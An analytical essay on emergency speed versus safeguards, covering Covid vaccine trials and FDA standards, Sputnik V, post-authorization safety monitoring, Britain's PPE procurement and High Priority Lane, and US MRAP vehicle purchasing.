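Vaccine companies usually test a candidate in animals, then in fewer than 100 people to look for safety problems (phase 1), then in up to a few hundred (phase 2), and finally in thousands (phase 3). GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that two companies said they work in sequence partly to limit their financial risk. Each phase is expensive, and its results help a company decide whether to pay for the next, so some of the usual delay protects the company's money rather than patients.

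Operation Warp Speed, a partnership of the US health and defense departments begun in May 2020, removed much of the financial reason to wait for trial results before manufacturing vaccines. By the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing them. It backed six candidates based on three technologies, in case one technology failed, and companies began large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still running. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government had promised to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorized them. If a vaccine failed its trial, the early manufacturing would have wasted money without exposing the public to a bad product.

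Overlapping the trial phases saved more time. All five companies that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. One told GAO that reviewing its phase 2 data took three weeks instead of the usual six months. All six companies still collected early safety data from a small group before enrolling thousands.

Some shortcuts reduced the evidence. At least half of the companies had not finished certain animal studies when they began injecting people. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from other vaccines made with the same technology. One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more than they needed. The first volunteers bore most of the added risk, because the large trial would test the chosen dose before the public received it.

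Regulators saved time through rolling review, assessing each package of data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. MHRA's *Freedom of Information request (FOI 22/826)* (2024) explains that the agency, Britain's medicines regulator, used this method for the Pfizer-BioNTech, Oxford-AstraZeneca and Moderna vaccines. The resulting permissions were temporary and covered only identified batches.

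### The Pfizer-BioNTech trial

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began their phase 3 trial in late July 2020. They planned to enrol 30,000 people and raised the target to 44,000 in September, according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance*. Half the participants, chosen at random, received two doses of the vaccine three weeks apart, and the other half received two injections of salt water. Neither the participants nor the staff assessing them knew who had received which. The researchers waited for participants to catch Covid-19 in everyday life and compared the two groups.

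The length of such a trial depends on how quickly cases accumulate. A severe epidemic makes waiting more harmful, but it also shortens the trial. Pfizer planned its final analysis for 164 cases. BioPharma Dive, a trade news site, reported that an independent committee could look at the data four times before then, first at 32 cases and next at 62. Success required the vaccine to be at least 77% effective at 32 cases, or at least 68% effective at 62.

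At 32 cases, a split of six in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group would have been enough. A rough calculation from those counts puts the vaccine's efficacy, the proportion by which it reduces cases, plausibly between 43% and 92%. That would have been good evidence that the vaccine worked but a poor estimate of how well.

Pfizer and the FDA later agreed to drop the analysis at 32 cases, and there were 94 cases by the time of the first analysis. The company announced on 9 November that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. In the final analysis, eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had caught Covid-19 at least a week after their second dose, an efficacy of 95%, with a margin of error from 90% to 98%. The FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December 2020. A week later it authorized Moderna's, which had a similar result in a trial of about 30,000 people.

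### The dispute over two months of follow-up

The FDA also asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so half of the participants had to be followed for at least that long. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's vaccine division, said that many of the side effects the agency might expect would probably have appeared by then. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, typically appears about six weeks after vaccination. Transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, can take closer to three months, but with a median of two months, some participants would have been in the trial long enough for it to appear.

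An efficacy result soon after vaccination also leaves open how well the vaccine works later. FDA slides list several questions that longer follow-up could help answer, including whether the vaccine prevents the most severe disease and whether fading immunity might make a later infection worse. Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's scientists, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that public confidence would depend on the rigour of the authorization criteria, including the length of follow-up.

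This was much higher than the legal minimum for an EUA, which is that a product "may be effective". The FDA had good reason to raise the standard, since it expected to offer the vaccine to hundreds of millions of healthy people. The agency had also lost credibility over hydroxychloroquine, and according to Roll Call, polls showed that most Americans expected President Trump to make it authorize a vaccine without enough evidence.

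The planned requirement became public in September, as RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) recounts. Trump was promising a vaccine before the 3 November election, and the White House blocked formal publication of the guidance. WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* reports the objection that there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the two-month requirement. On the morning of 6 October, the FDA published the standard anyway, in an appendix to its papers for a meeting of outside vaccine advisers. The White House dropped its objection, and the agency issued the formal guidance that afternoon. Trump called the new rules "just another political hit job".

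Marks had given medical reasons, so the White House's stated objection was wrong. The exact length was still a judgement, which Marks described as "reasonably aggressive" but in the middle of the range. Even a six-week median would have come too late for authorization before the election, so while it's fair to ask whether the FDA chose two months in order to miss it, the timing gives little support for that. Pfizer expected to reach the two-month median in mid-November, so it would have reached six weeks around the start of the month, with no time left for an application, a review and a public meeting before the vote.

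The epidemic justified urgency, but the election date had no bearing on how fast people were dying, so the administration's insistence on that date was strategic urgency. The drug companies stood to profit from early sales, yet their trade groups supported the FDA. One group, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, had asked the administration to publish the standard to strengthen public confidence.

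The FDA published its standard before anyone knew the results, which made it much harder for officials to relax it once promising results came in. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who sat on Pfizer's board, thought the dispute had little practical effect because the companies already knew what the agency wanted. But a standard known only to the FDA and the companies would have been easier to lower quietly.

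When the advisers met on 22 October, some thought two months might be too short, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines*. Sheldon Toubman, the committee's consumer representative, also worried that most of the trials counted Covid-19 of any severity as their main outcome, RAPS reports. His concern was reasonable, because Pfizer's trial eventually recorded only ten severe cases after the first dose. Nine were in the placebo group, which was encouraging but left the size of the effect on severe disease uncertain.

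### Did the wait cost lives?

The follow-up rule probably delayed Pfizer's application for authorization, but by eleven days at most. The company announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked, and it applied on 20 November. If it had kept the interim analysis planned at 32 cases and applied immediately afterward, it might have gained about four weeks.

A rough calculation can estimate how many deaths the vaccine could have prevented in those days. Suppose the doses ready at authorization could protect three million people, and one in 1,000 of them would otherwise have died of Covid-19 each week, which is plausible for a winter peak if many lived in nursing homes. If the vaccine prevented 80% of those deaths, each week of delay meant 2,400 preventable deaths. Eleven days meant about 3,800, and four weeks would have meant 9,600. The true figures could be much lower, because the first doses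 also went to hospital staff and nursing homes took weeks to vaccinate their residents.

The wait also provided safety information. About 19,000 vaccinated people contributed to the safety data, and half of them had been followed for at least two months. If a delayed side effect appears in none of 9,500 people, it probably affects fewer than one in 3,000. A side effect at that rate would still harm about 67,000 of 200 million people, so two months of follow-up could rule out only fairly common problems. The last eleven days added little, since many participants had already passed six weeks, but applying in October would have meant giving up much more safety information.

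The effect on trust may have mattered more. About 55 million Americans were 65 or older. If an authorization that looked political had put off one in 100 of them, and one in 100 of those people had died for lack of a vaccine, 5,500 people would have died, more than the estimated number of deaths from the eleven days. Pew Research Center polls found that the share of Americans who would take a vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, then recovered to 60% in November. The recovery followed the trial results as well as the new standard, so the polls can't show how much the standard helped. But after a fall of 21 points in four months, a further loss of one point is plausible.

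The review was a better place to save time than the trials. The FDA took three weeks to decide after Pfizer applied. Britain, whose regulator also relied on the large trial, authorized the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States. On the same rough assumptions, authorizing it nine days earlier in the United States would have saved about 3,100 lives. The FDA spent part of the time on a detailed analysis of the data and a public meeting of its advisers, which probably helped confidence. But more staff or an earlier meeting might have shortened the wait without weakening the evidence.

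### Russia approved first and tested later

Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, before its large trial had begun. The evidence came from two studies with 76 volunteers in total. All of them received the vaccine or one of its components, so there was no placebo group. The studies could show an immune response and common side effects, but not protection from disease.

The vaccine turned out to work. In February 2021 the *Lancet* published interim results from a trial of about 20,000 people, showing 91.6% efficacy, although some outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. This doesn't justify the decision in August, when nobody could have known the result, because many vaccines produce antibodies in early trials and then fail in large ones.

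Russia also gained very little time from approving its vaccine early. It still had to manufacture the doses and vaccinate people, and Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December, only three days before Britain. The early approval mainly let Russia claim to be first. In a Levada Center poll in early 2021, 62% of Russians said they did not want Sputnik V. The early approval gave Russians a reason to distrust official medicine, though they also had others.

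### What monitoring after authorization caught

Even a trial of 44,000 people is too small to detect very rare side effects, and it can exclude the people most likely to have them. The Pfizer and Moderna trials excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines, and soon after the rollout began, doctors reported cases of anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction. GAO gives early rates of 11.1 cases per million doses for Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 for Moderna's. More than 70% of the cases began within 15 minutes of the injection, so clinics could catch most of them by asking people to wait.

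The FDA authorized the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in February 2021, and on 13 April federal health officials recommended pausing its use. Six women, among about 6.8 million people vaccinated, had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and had low levels of platelets, which help blood clot. The pause gave officials time to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. Ten days later, officials had found 15 cases, about two per million doses, and they let vaccination resume with a warning.

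At that rate, a trial with 22,000 vaccinated people had about a 4% chance of including even one case. Johnson & Johnson's trial did include a vaccinated man with a similar clot. The company paused the trial in October 2020 to investigate, but a single case could not establish the cause. The monitoring system found the pattern within two months of authorization, but the FDA waited until May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, to restrict the vaccine to people who could not or would not take a different one.

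Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, was more common but affected mainly young men, usually within days of a second dose of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. Israel's health ministry warned of it in the spring of 2021, and the FDA added a warning in June. Early American reports suggested about 40 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29. At that rate, a trial would need about 75,000 vaccinated young men to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Both the clots and the myocarditis appeared soon after vaccination, so detecting them required more people, and a longer wait before authorization would not have helped.

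Authorization also made it harder to complete the long-term comparison with placebo. Pfizer began offering the real vaccine to people in the placebo group in December 2020 because it was difficult to justify leaving them unprotected, so the comparison group gradually disappeared. The trial still showed efficacy falling to about 84% between four and six months after the second dose, which two months of follow-up could not have revealed. After that, researchers had to rely mostly on observational studies.

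### Factories that the FDA had not inspected

The FDA did authorize the Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson vaccines without its usual factory inspections, as RAPS's *FDA issued vaccine EUAs without facility inspections* reports from a GAO review. It had inspected 14 of the 18 sites in the previous ten years, 13 of them within about four years. It had not previously inspected the other four, including one that made the tiny fat particles that carry the active ingredient in Pfizer's vaccine. It also relied on company records, site visits and reports from foreign regulators.

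Old inspections are a weak substitute for new ones when a factory is hiring quickly and making a new product. The worst failure occurred at a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, which was making ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021, material from one vaccine contaminated a batch of the other and ruined up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors then found serious problems with the building, equipment, quality control and staff training.

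The contaminated batch did not reach the public, because quality tests caught it and the FDA had not yet authorized the plant to supply finished vaccine. Starting production early had put money and supply at risk, but the FDA still had to clear the plant before anyone received doses made there. By July 2021 the FDA no longer objected to the plant resuming production of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

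### The UK Inquiry's judgement in 2026

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry into the government's handling of the pandemic, published its report on vaccines and treatments in April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, its chair, Baroness Hallett, called the vaccines one of the pandemic's success stories and concluded that they had gone through rigorous trials and regulatory approval. She credited decades of earlier research, existing scientific networks and the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail, so much of the speed of 2020 came from work done before the emergency.

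One study that Hallett cites estimates that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. That averages about 4,000 a week. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without vaccines, but it suggests how many more people would have died if development had taken ten years. Years of delay between trial phases would have done far more harm than the days in dispute at the end.

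Hallett found that regulators had identified safety concerns quickly, but recommended giving them up-to-date patient data from across the UK so that they could monitor new products faster and more fully. Britain already combined formal studies with reports from patients and doctors, collected through its Yellow Card scheme, according to the regulator's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Individual reports can point to a possible problem, but regulators need records of everyone vaccinated to tell whether an illness is more common than it would have been without the vaccine.

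The inquiry was more critical of how the state treated people injured by the vaccines. Britain and the United States had given manufacturers broad protection from lawsuits, so injured people depended largely on government schemes. The British scheme pays a fixed £120,000, but only to people it assesses as at least 60% disabled. The state had asked people to accept a small risk partly to protect others, yet those with serious injuries below that threshold received nothing from the scheme. Hallett concluded that the scheme needed reform, and Newswav's *Covid inquiry* quotes the report's suggestion of a graduated threshold.

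## Britain's pandemic purchases of protective equipment

In spring 2020, British hospitals and care homes were running short of the masks, gowns, aprons and gloves known as personal protective equipment (PPE). The Department of Health and Social Care bought more through about 400 contracts, all awarded directly, without competition. The urgency was real, but the government had partly created it by letting its emergency stockpile run down. Suppliers recommended by ministers, MPs and other prominent people also got faster treatment through a channel called the High Priority Lane, or VIP lane. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on procurement, *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), puts PPE spending by the UK's four governments at about £14.9 billion. The UK government wrote off £9.9 billion of unused PPE.

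### The legal test for a direct award

A public body that wants to make a large purchase normally has to advertise the contract and let suppliers compete, which takes at least 40 to 65 days. Ministers did not need emergency legislation such as the Coronavirus Act 2020 to avoid this, because ordinary procurement law already contained an exception. Regulation 32(2)(c) of *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015*, which follows European Union law, allows a direct award on four conditions:

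- There is "extreme urgency", so the buyer cannot meet the time limits for a competition.
- Events that the buyer could not have foreseen caused the urgency.
- The circumstances are not attributable to the buyer. Regulation 32(4) adds this rule against self-created urgency.
- The buyer uses the exception only as far as is "strictly necessary".

*Direct Award of Contract* (Goudie, 2021) cites a High Court judge who called the procedure a departure from the "normal requirement" of open competition. The exception waives only the requirement to hold a competition, so the department still had to treat suppliers equally and publish a notice of each contract within 30 days.

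Extreme urgency was easy to show in March 2020. Cabinet Office analysts found on 19 March that England would use up its aprons and some types of mask in less than two weeks, so even a 40-day competition would have ended nearly four weeks too late. The case for urgency weakened as supplies arrived, and by the end of June the department had stopped looking for new suppliers. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Urgent procurements* suggests that buyers in this position ask whether they could hold at least a limited competition.

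It is harder to say whether the events were unforeseeable. Since 2005 the government's risk register had ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country, and Hallett calls the disruption of global supply chains a predictable consequence of a pandemic. But if "foreseeable" covered everything on a risk register, the exception would be useless in the disasters that governments most expect. A more workable test is whether the buyer could have foreseen this particular shortage in time to hold a competition. By that test, the department had a good case in March and a weaker one each month afterwards. Browne Jacobson, another law firm, made a similar point that summer in *Extreme urgency?* (2020), arguing that a pandemic may stop being unforeseeable some months after it takes hold.

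The department was most open to challenge under the rule that a buyer cannot rely on urgency it created itself. Public Health England, which managed the PPE stockpile for the department, had let stocks fall far below target. In October 2019 England held 21.9% of its target for aprons and 24.4% of its target for gloves. Expert advisers had recommended buying 20 million gowns in June 2019, but the purchase did not begin until February 2020, and the stockpile contained no gowns until then.

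Even a full stockpile would have been too small. Planners had designed it for a 15-week wave of influenza and for use only in hospitals, but the first wave of Covid-19 lasted about six months and care homes needed PPE too. Standing contracts for emergency supplies also failed when demand surged worldwide. Much of the shortage, and the urgency it caused, would therefore have happened even if the department had not neglected its stocks. But if the planning assumptions also count as the department's doing, it created nearly all of the urgency itself.

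A court that took the second view could have barred the department from buying gowns by direct award in April 2020, and nurses would have suffered for the planners' mistakes. No court cancelled a PPE contract on this ground.

The last condition limits how much a buyer can order and for how long. An order covering the next few weeks is much easier to justify under it than a long-term contract. In June 2020 the department asked the Treasury to approve a long-term contract for British-made PPE worth £307.6 million. Stephen Barclay, the Treasury minister in charge of public spending, agreed "reluctantly". A shortage expected to last weeks does not explain why suppliers could not compete for long-term work, though building up British manufacturing may have been sensible.

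### How the High Priority Lane worked

On 10 April 2020 the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, publicly appealed for offers of PPE. Cabinet Office officials had advised against this until the department had a proper system for sorting the replies. About 15,000 suppliers made 25,000 offers in roughly 15 weeks, and the buying team could not keep up.

Companies and individuals had also been making offers directly to ministers, MPs and senior officials, who passed them on and often kept asking what had happened to them. In March, Emily Lawson, a director at NHS England working on PPE supply, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox. This became the High Priority Lane, which ran until May.

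At first only ministers, their special advisers and senior officials knew the lane existed. But officials also put offers from Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs and trade unions into it. Rachel Reeves, then an opposition spokesperson, referred about 20 suppliers to the Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove, and officials rejected them all as unsuitable. Hallett's analysis of evidence from people who referred successful suppliers suggests that nearly two-thirds of them had made no checks on the suppliers.

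Officials sorted offers in the lane by less demanding criteria and aimed to contact each supplier within 24 hours. A caseworker then gave the supplier feedback that helped it improve an incomplete offer. Of the team's roughly 508 officials, 38 worked on the lane, including some of the more experienced buyers. After the initial sorting, every offer went through the same eight-step process and supplier checks. Officials, not ministers, made the final decisions.

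A faster start mattered because good offers could take weeks to process, and officials generally no longer considered an offer credible after two weeks. If two suppliers offered the same gowns at the same price, the one in the ordinary queue could therefore lose because nobody had dealt with its offer in time.

Meller Designs, a fashion company, shows how the lane could help a well-connected supplier. Its owner was a friend of Gove and had donated to his Conservative leadership campaign. After two emails to Gove's office produced no response from the buying team, the owner spoke to Gove, who asked staff to make sure officials considered the company's offers. Procurement documents recorded that the owner had "Michael Gove's ear". The company won seven contracts worth about £164 million. Gove told the Inquiry that ministers had no influence over awards, and Hallett found no evidence of corruption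 in the final decisions. However, she points out that officials had no reason to record such connections unless the connections affected how they treated an offer.

### The checks that came late or missed their target

Before signing a contract, a buyer normally checks whether the supplier is financially sound and able to deliver. At first the department had only one or two people checking British companies, and they could complete about 20 checks a day. Officials therefore left most checks until a contract was nearly ready, when the pressure to sign was greatest. They usually had 24 to 48 hours to check each supplier, and from April only four hours for a promising one. The National Crime Agency began comparing suppliers with its fraud intelligence only in May. It checked 6,269 companies and identified 40 as higher risk. The department had no effective anti-fraud strategy until 1 June, a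 month before it stopped seeking new suppliers.

The check for conflicts of interest was too narrow. New suppliers filled in a form about their connections with the health department and its agencies, but not with the rest of government. An adviser to Ayanda Capital, an investment firm, had been a member of the Board of Trade, which advises the government, and an official in the trade department vouched for the adviser. Ayanda could truthfully declare no conflict, and it won a £252.5 million contract for masks.

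The Treasury tried to control prices by telling the department to make reasonable attempts to pay no more than 25% above the average. But officials calculated that average from prices paid over two weeks in a market where prices were rising, so the limit rose too. If every purchase had used the full allowance, prices could have tripled in ten weeks without breaking the rule. The department's teams made this worse by sometimes bidding against each other for the same goods, with one buying directly from manufacturers and distributors in China and another buying from intermediaries.

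Officials generally could not check the quality of PPE until it reached Britain, and resolving the doubts about it took until June 2023.

The Treasury was supposed to examine the department's spending, but the department could answer its questions by pointing to the shortage. In March 2020 Barclay's office expressed "deep discomfort" about the checks on a $20 million purchase, then approved it because the department said that only two weeks of stock remained. Approval was probably right at that point. By January 2021 the shortage was a much weaker argument, yet Barclay was still complaining about last-minute and retrospective requests. That winter the Treasury refused retrospective approval for £13 billion of PPE spending, which put an irregularity in the department's accounts but came too late to stop the purchases.

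### Whether the favoured offers were better

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in November 2020 that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the lane had won contracts, or about one in ten. Outside it, 104 of 14,892 had done so, fewer than one in 100. The Inquiry's figures are 54 of 430 suppliers in the lane and 160 of 15,194 outside it. On those figures, suppliers in the lane were about 12 times as likely to win a contract. (Hallett gives 13, from rounded percentages.)

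This gap does not by itself prove favouritism. If ministers' contacts included many experienced importers, and the ordinary queue was full of people with nothing usable to sell, a fair process could produce a similar result. Chris Hall, a manager in the buying team, argued that the advantage came "from the nature of the offers in the queue". One way to test this is to look at the contracts that followed. If offers in the lane were much better, those contracts should have gone at least as well as the others. The department's data, as Hallett reports them, allow a rough comparison:

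| | High Priority Lane | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 117 | 257 |
| Total value | £4.2 billion | about £4.4 billion |
| Average value | about £36 million | about £17 million |
| Awarded directly to a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality problem | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

Contracts from the lane were more than twice as likely to have a confirmed quality problem, but they were also about twice as large, and a larger order may have more chances to go wrong. The difference almost disappears when measured against spending, with 5.0 problem contracts per £1 billion in the lane and 4.3 outside it. Average prices were also higher in the lane, but the department may have signed more of those contracts early, when everyone was paying more, and the averages don't account for differences in specification. The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption's *Covid-19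 Inquiry reveals scale of UK pandemic PPE procurement failure* reports larger differences, with VIP contracts failing at three times the standard rate and costing 80% more per unit. The same caveats about size and timing apply to those comparisons.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that suppliers in the lane were worse. But officials had given them priority in the belief that they were better, and nothing in these figures supports that belief. The low share of manufacturers counts against it, since officials themselves had more confidence in an offer the closer the seller was to the factory. (The data on manufacturers are incomplete, especially for contracts outside the lane.)

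### How much of the waste was avoidable

Buying some surplus was justified for the sake of safety. Suppose a gown costs £5 and prevents harm worth £50 if a nurse needs it. Ordering one more gown is then worthwhile as long as the chance of needing it is above one in ten, even though the last gowns ordered would probably go unused. Hallett accepts that too much PPE was better than too little.

The calculation depends on a good estimate of need, which the department did not have. It had no reliable figures for how much PPE hospitals held or how fast they were using it, so at first it bought as if they held none. With better information, it could have ordered less without raising the risk of running out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026), the press notice for the report, calls the waste avoidable. That is too strong if it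 means all £9.9 billion, since the full report says excess was difficult to avoid given what buyers knew at the time. But buyers lacked much of the information because nobody had built a system to collect it before the pandemic.

Fraud appears to explain only a small part of the loss. The department estimated that it lost £256 million to PPE fraud, less than 3% of the write-off, although such an estimate can miss undetected fraud. Unsuitable goods were a bigger problem. The department classified 3.86 billion items as unfit to send on to users and considered £2.6 billion of public money at risk.

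### Three readings of the lane

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on 14 July 2026. Its *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) calls the lane "a misguided attempt at prioritisation" that embedded unfairness, but attributes it to a lack of readiness rather than ill intention.

Hancock had told the Inquiry that criticism of the lane was "wholly naive" about the circumstances, according to The Independent's *Criticism of PPE contract system ‘wholly naive’, Hancock tells Covid inquiry*. Those circumstances explain why officials wanted a separate team. Influential people would keep calling whatever the website told them to do, and having a few staff handle their calls could free everyone else to work. Some officials considered this the lesser of two evils. But the team could have answered the calls without moving the callers' offers up the queue. Giving those offers priority also slowed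 other purchases. An internal update in April 2020 recorded that "VIP escalation" was obstructing better opportunities with larger manufacturers. Northern Ireland used one sorting system for all offers and reported no difficulty with the volume, though it had far fewer people to supply.

Campaigners say the system was biased towards the governing party's contacts. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 5 report* quotes the barrister Pete Weatherby, who asked why Britain had a lane for ministers' friends when no other country did. The Inquiry's procurement expert, Albert Sanchez-Graells, could not find one elsewhere either. Of the 36 people who referred successful suppliers, 15 had a connection with the Conservative Party and none with any other party. This may be largely because the people who knew about the lane were mainly Conservative ministers and their advisers. But a lane known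 mainly to one party will favour that party's contacts even if nobody intends it to.

Hallett agrees with much of this and calls the system "inherently biased" towards people with government connections. She differs from the campaigners mainly over motive and blame. Her finding that there was no cronyism or corruption concerns the final decisions to award or reject contracts. The lane gave connected suppliers an advantage earlier, when officials chose which offers to deal with first. Even if every final decision was honest, the winners would still have included too many people with connections.

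### What the reviews achieved

The National Audit Office published the first official figures on the lane's success rate about six months after the lane closed, but auditors cannot cancel a contract or recover money.

In a case brought by the campaign group Good Law Project, the High Court ruled in February 2021 that the Health Secretary had broken the law by publishing contracts late. Hallett reports that the department missed the 30-day deadline for 504 of 535 notices. Officials had to compile the notices by hand under extreme pressure, which is a fair excuse for the first weeks. Hancock told the Inquiry that the approach was to "deal with any legal headaches later". The delay mattered more than it would have in normal times because, without competition, publication was the main way for outsiders to compare prices and suppliers, and they couldn't do so while the department was still buying.

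In January 2022 the High Court held that the lane was unlawful because it breached the duty to treat suppliers equally. The judge cancelled none of the contracts and thought the companies would very probably have won contracts anyway. The ruling makes it harder for a future government to defend a similar lane, but it did not help suppliers whose offers had lapsed in the ordinary queue.

The government's best-known attempt to recover money was against PPE Medpro, a company that had come through the high-priority lane. In October 2025 the High Court ordered it to repay about £122 million for surgical gowns because it had not shown that they were properly sterilised. The company had begun insolvency proceedings the day before, and it missed the payment deadline two weeks later. A government that pays a new company with few assets may win in court and still not get its money back, so it is most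 useful to check a supplier's finances before paying.

Other recoveries have also been modest. By December 2024 the department had recovered about £63 million of the £256 million it believed it had lost to fraud. A year later Tom Hayhoe, the Treasury-appointed Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, reported that legal claims worth £325 million were continuing and that the government might recover a further £95 million. He also supported the department's proposal to drop claims worth £762 million because they had little chance of success. The Serious Fraud Office received 195 reports of suspected fraud involving PPE and test kits and has not prosecuted anyone. Prosecutors in England and Wales told the Inquiry of only one criminal investigation into PPE procurement, which concerns PPE Medpro.

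The Inquiry could demand documents and question ministers in public, so it produced the fullest account, but six years after the purchases it found the government's data poorly organised and sometimes missing. It has withheld its chapter on PPE Medpro to avoid prejudicing possible criminal proceedings, and will publish it when those end or the order restricting it is lifted. Fulop (2026) argues in *The PPE scandal has been exposed. Now we need accountability* that meaningful accountability is still largely absent, and the record of recoveries and prosecutions supports her.

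### The Procurement Act 2023 and the Inquiry's recommendations

The Procurement Act 2023 came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in February 2025. It keeps the exception for extreme urgency and still excludes urgency that the buyer caused. It also allows ministers to make regulations permitting direct awards when they consider this necessary to protect life, health or public order. Local Government Lawyer's *Public procurement and extreme urgency*, which discusses the power as it stood in the bill, explains that officials had repeatedly asked when a long crisis becomes foreseeable. The new power makes the answer clearer but relies more on a minister's judgement of what is necessary.

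Buyers must now publish information before, when and after they make a direct award. Earlier notice gives outsiders a chance to spot a problem before the government is committed. The Act also requires an assessment of conflicts of interest and a central website for notices, and a new unit can investigate breaches. A website alone will not ensure prompt publication, since Scotland had required a single one for years and its health procurement body still published 59 of 74 PPE notices late. According to Saunders' *Procurement at what price*, Sanchez-Graells told the Inquiry that the Act does not adequately deal with many of the problems that arose during Covid.

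Hallett made 11 recommendations. For emergency purchases, she wants officials to judge all offers by objective criteria, with no high priority lane. She also wants software to automatically collect contract information for publication. Each health department should agree in advance with its treasury or finance ministry how to approve urgent spending. Several other recommendations are meant to keep governments from creating urgency themselves. They include training a reserve of emergency buyers, testing procurement in pandemic exercises, and keeping at least three months of PPE for the whole health and care system, with published annual inspections.

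The government would have to pay to store a stockpile of that size and to replace the PPE as it expired. But three months is longer than the 40 to 65 days a competition normally takes. If the stock lasted as planned, the government could buy the first urgent supplies by direct award and hold a competition for the rest before running out.

The government had already published a pandemic strategy in March 2026, which Hallett welcomed as a start. The government took six months to answer her vaccines report, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026). If it took as long to answer her procurement report, the response would come in January 2027, six months before the date she wants the new stockpile in place by.

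## Armoured vehicles and war contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan

The US government also bought in a hurry during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, with very uneven results. The Pentagon ordered thousands of mine-resistant vehicles before it had finished testing them, and fewer than 1% proved unfit to send to troops. In the same years, US agencies lost tens of billions of dollars on contracts for food, fuel, construction and training. Officials bought the vehicles and much of the support under the same type of contract, which let them keep placing orders as needs grew. Nine companies held such contracts for the vehicles, and test results helped decide how many each could sell. But under the Army's largest support contract, one company got every order for years without competing for any of them.

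### Requests from the field before 2007

A mine-resistant ambush protected (MRAP) vehicle has a high, V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a bomb buried in the road. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 of these vehicles. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) notes that Marine commanders had identified similar needs since January 2004. The Pentagon's inspector general found, in an audit published by the watchdog group POGO, that the department knew of the threat from mines and roadside bombs before 2003 but went into Iraq without having acquired such vehicles.

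The inspector general's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) recounts that General Michael Hagee, the head of the Marine Corps, decided in June 2005 to replace all its Humvees in the war zone with an armoured version. In August, officials stopped processing the MRAP request. According to Stars and Stripes' *Probe Marine Corps officials abandoned urgent 2005 request for MRAPs* (2008), the inspector general found that the armoured Humvee did not adequately protect Marines from bombs exploding underneath it, and that such attacks were increasing.

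*MRAP Sheet* (2008), a post on Military.com, defended the Marine Corps, arguing that hundreds of urgent requests were arriving and that other commanders thought the Humvee better balanced protection and mobility. General Dennis Hejlik, who had signed the request for MRAPs, said in 2007 that the request was for vehicles to be bought within two to five years. CBS News reports that the inspector general rejected this because the request clearly described the need as urgent and "priority 1".

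Armoured Humvees were a reasonable stopgap, since the Marines could get them sooner. Closing the MRAP request is harder to defend, because officials could have bought a few MRAPs for testing while the Humvees were arriving. Hagee told investigators that choosing the Humvee was never meant to rule out MRAPs.

The Marine Corps signed its first MRAP contract in November 2006, 21 months after the request. The first vehicles were ready for operations in October 2007, about 33 months after the request. Almost two-thirds of the delay came before there was a contract, for reasons unrelated to testing. The urgency in 2007 was real but partly self-created, and insisting on the full sequence of tests at that point would have made the troops suffer for the earlier delay.

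### How the Pentagon bought and tested at the same time

In May 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. He also gave it a rating that required suppliers to put MRAP contracts ahead of contracts without the rating. The Navy's head of acquisition had told the buyers to move as fast as possible without skipping any mandatory step. They did this by carrying out the steps at the same time.

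In *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO's Michael Sullivan (2009) told Congress that the approach had succeeded and described how it worked. The Marine Corps, which bought the vehicles for all the services, asked only for designs based on proven technology and kept its requirements to a minimum. It bought a first batch of 144 vehicles from one company without competition while running a competition for the rest. By early 2007 it had contracts with nine companies and had ordered four test vehicles from each.

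Those first test orders committed the government to only 36 vehicles. One company could not deliver its four in time, and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. It then ordered 395 vehicles from five of the remaining seven companies and continued testing. Later orders depended on further test results, price, production rates and other factors. Five companies eventually received nearly all the orders.

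The tests became harder as the orders grew. The first phase, from March 2007, covered protection against blasts and basic driving. Later phases added radios and other equipment, stronger explosives and 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle. Operational tests, in which troops used the vehicles on simulated missions, began in October 2007. Companies had built 1,278 vehicles by then, and 9,946 by the time those tests ended in June 2008.

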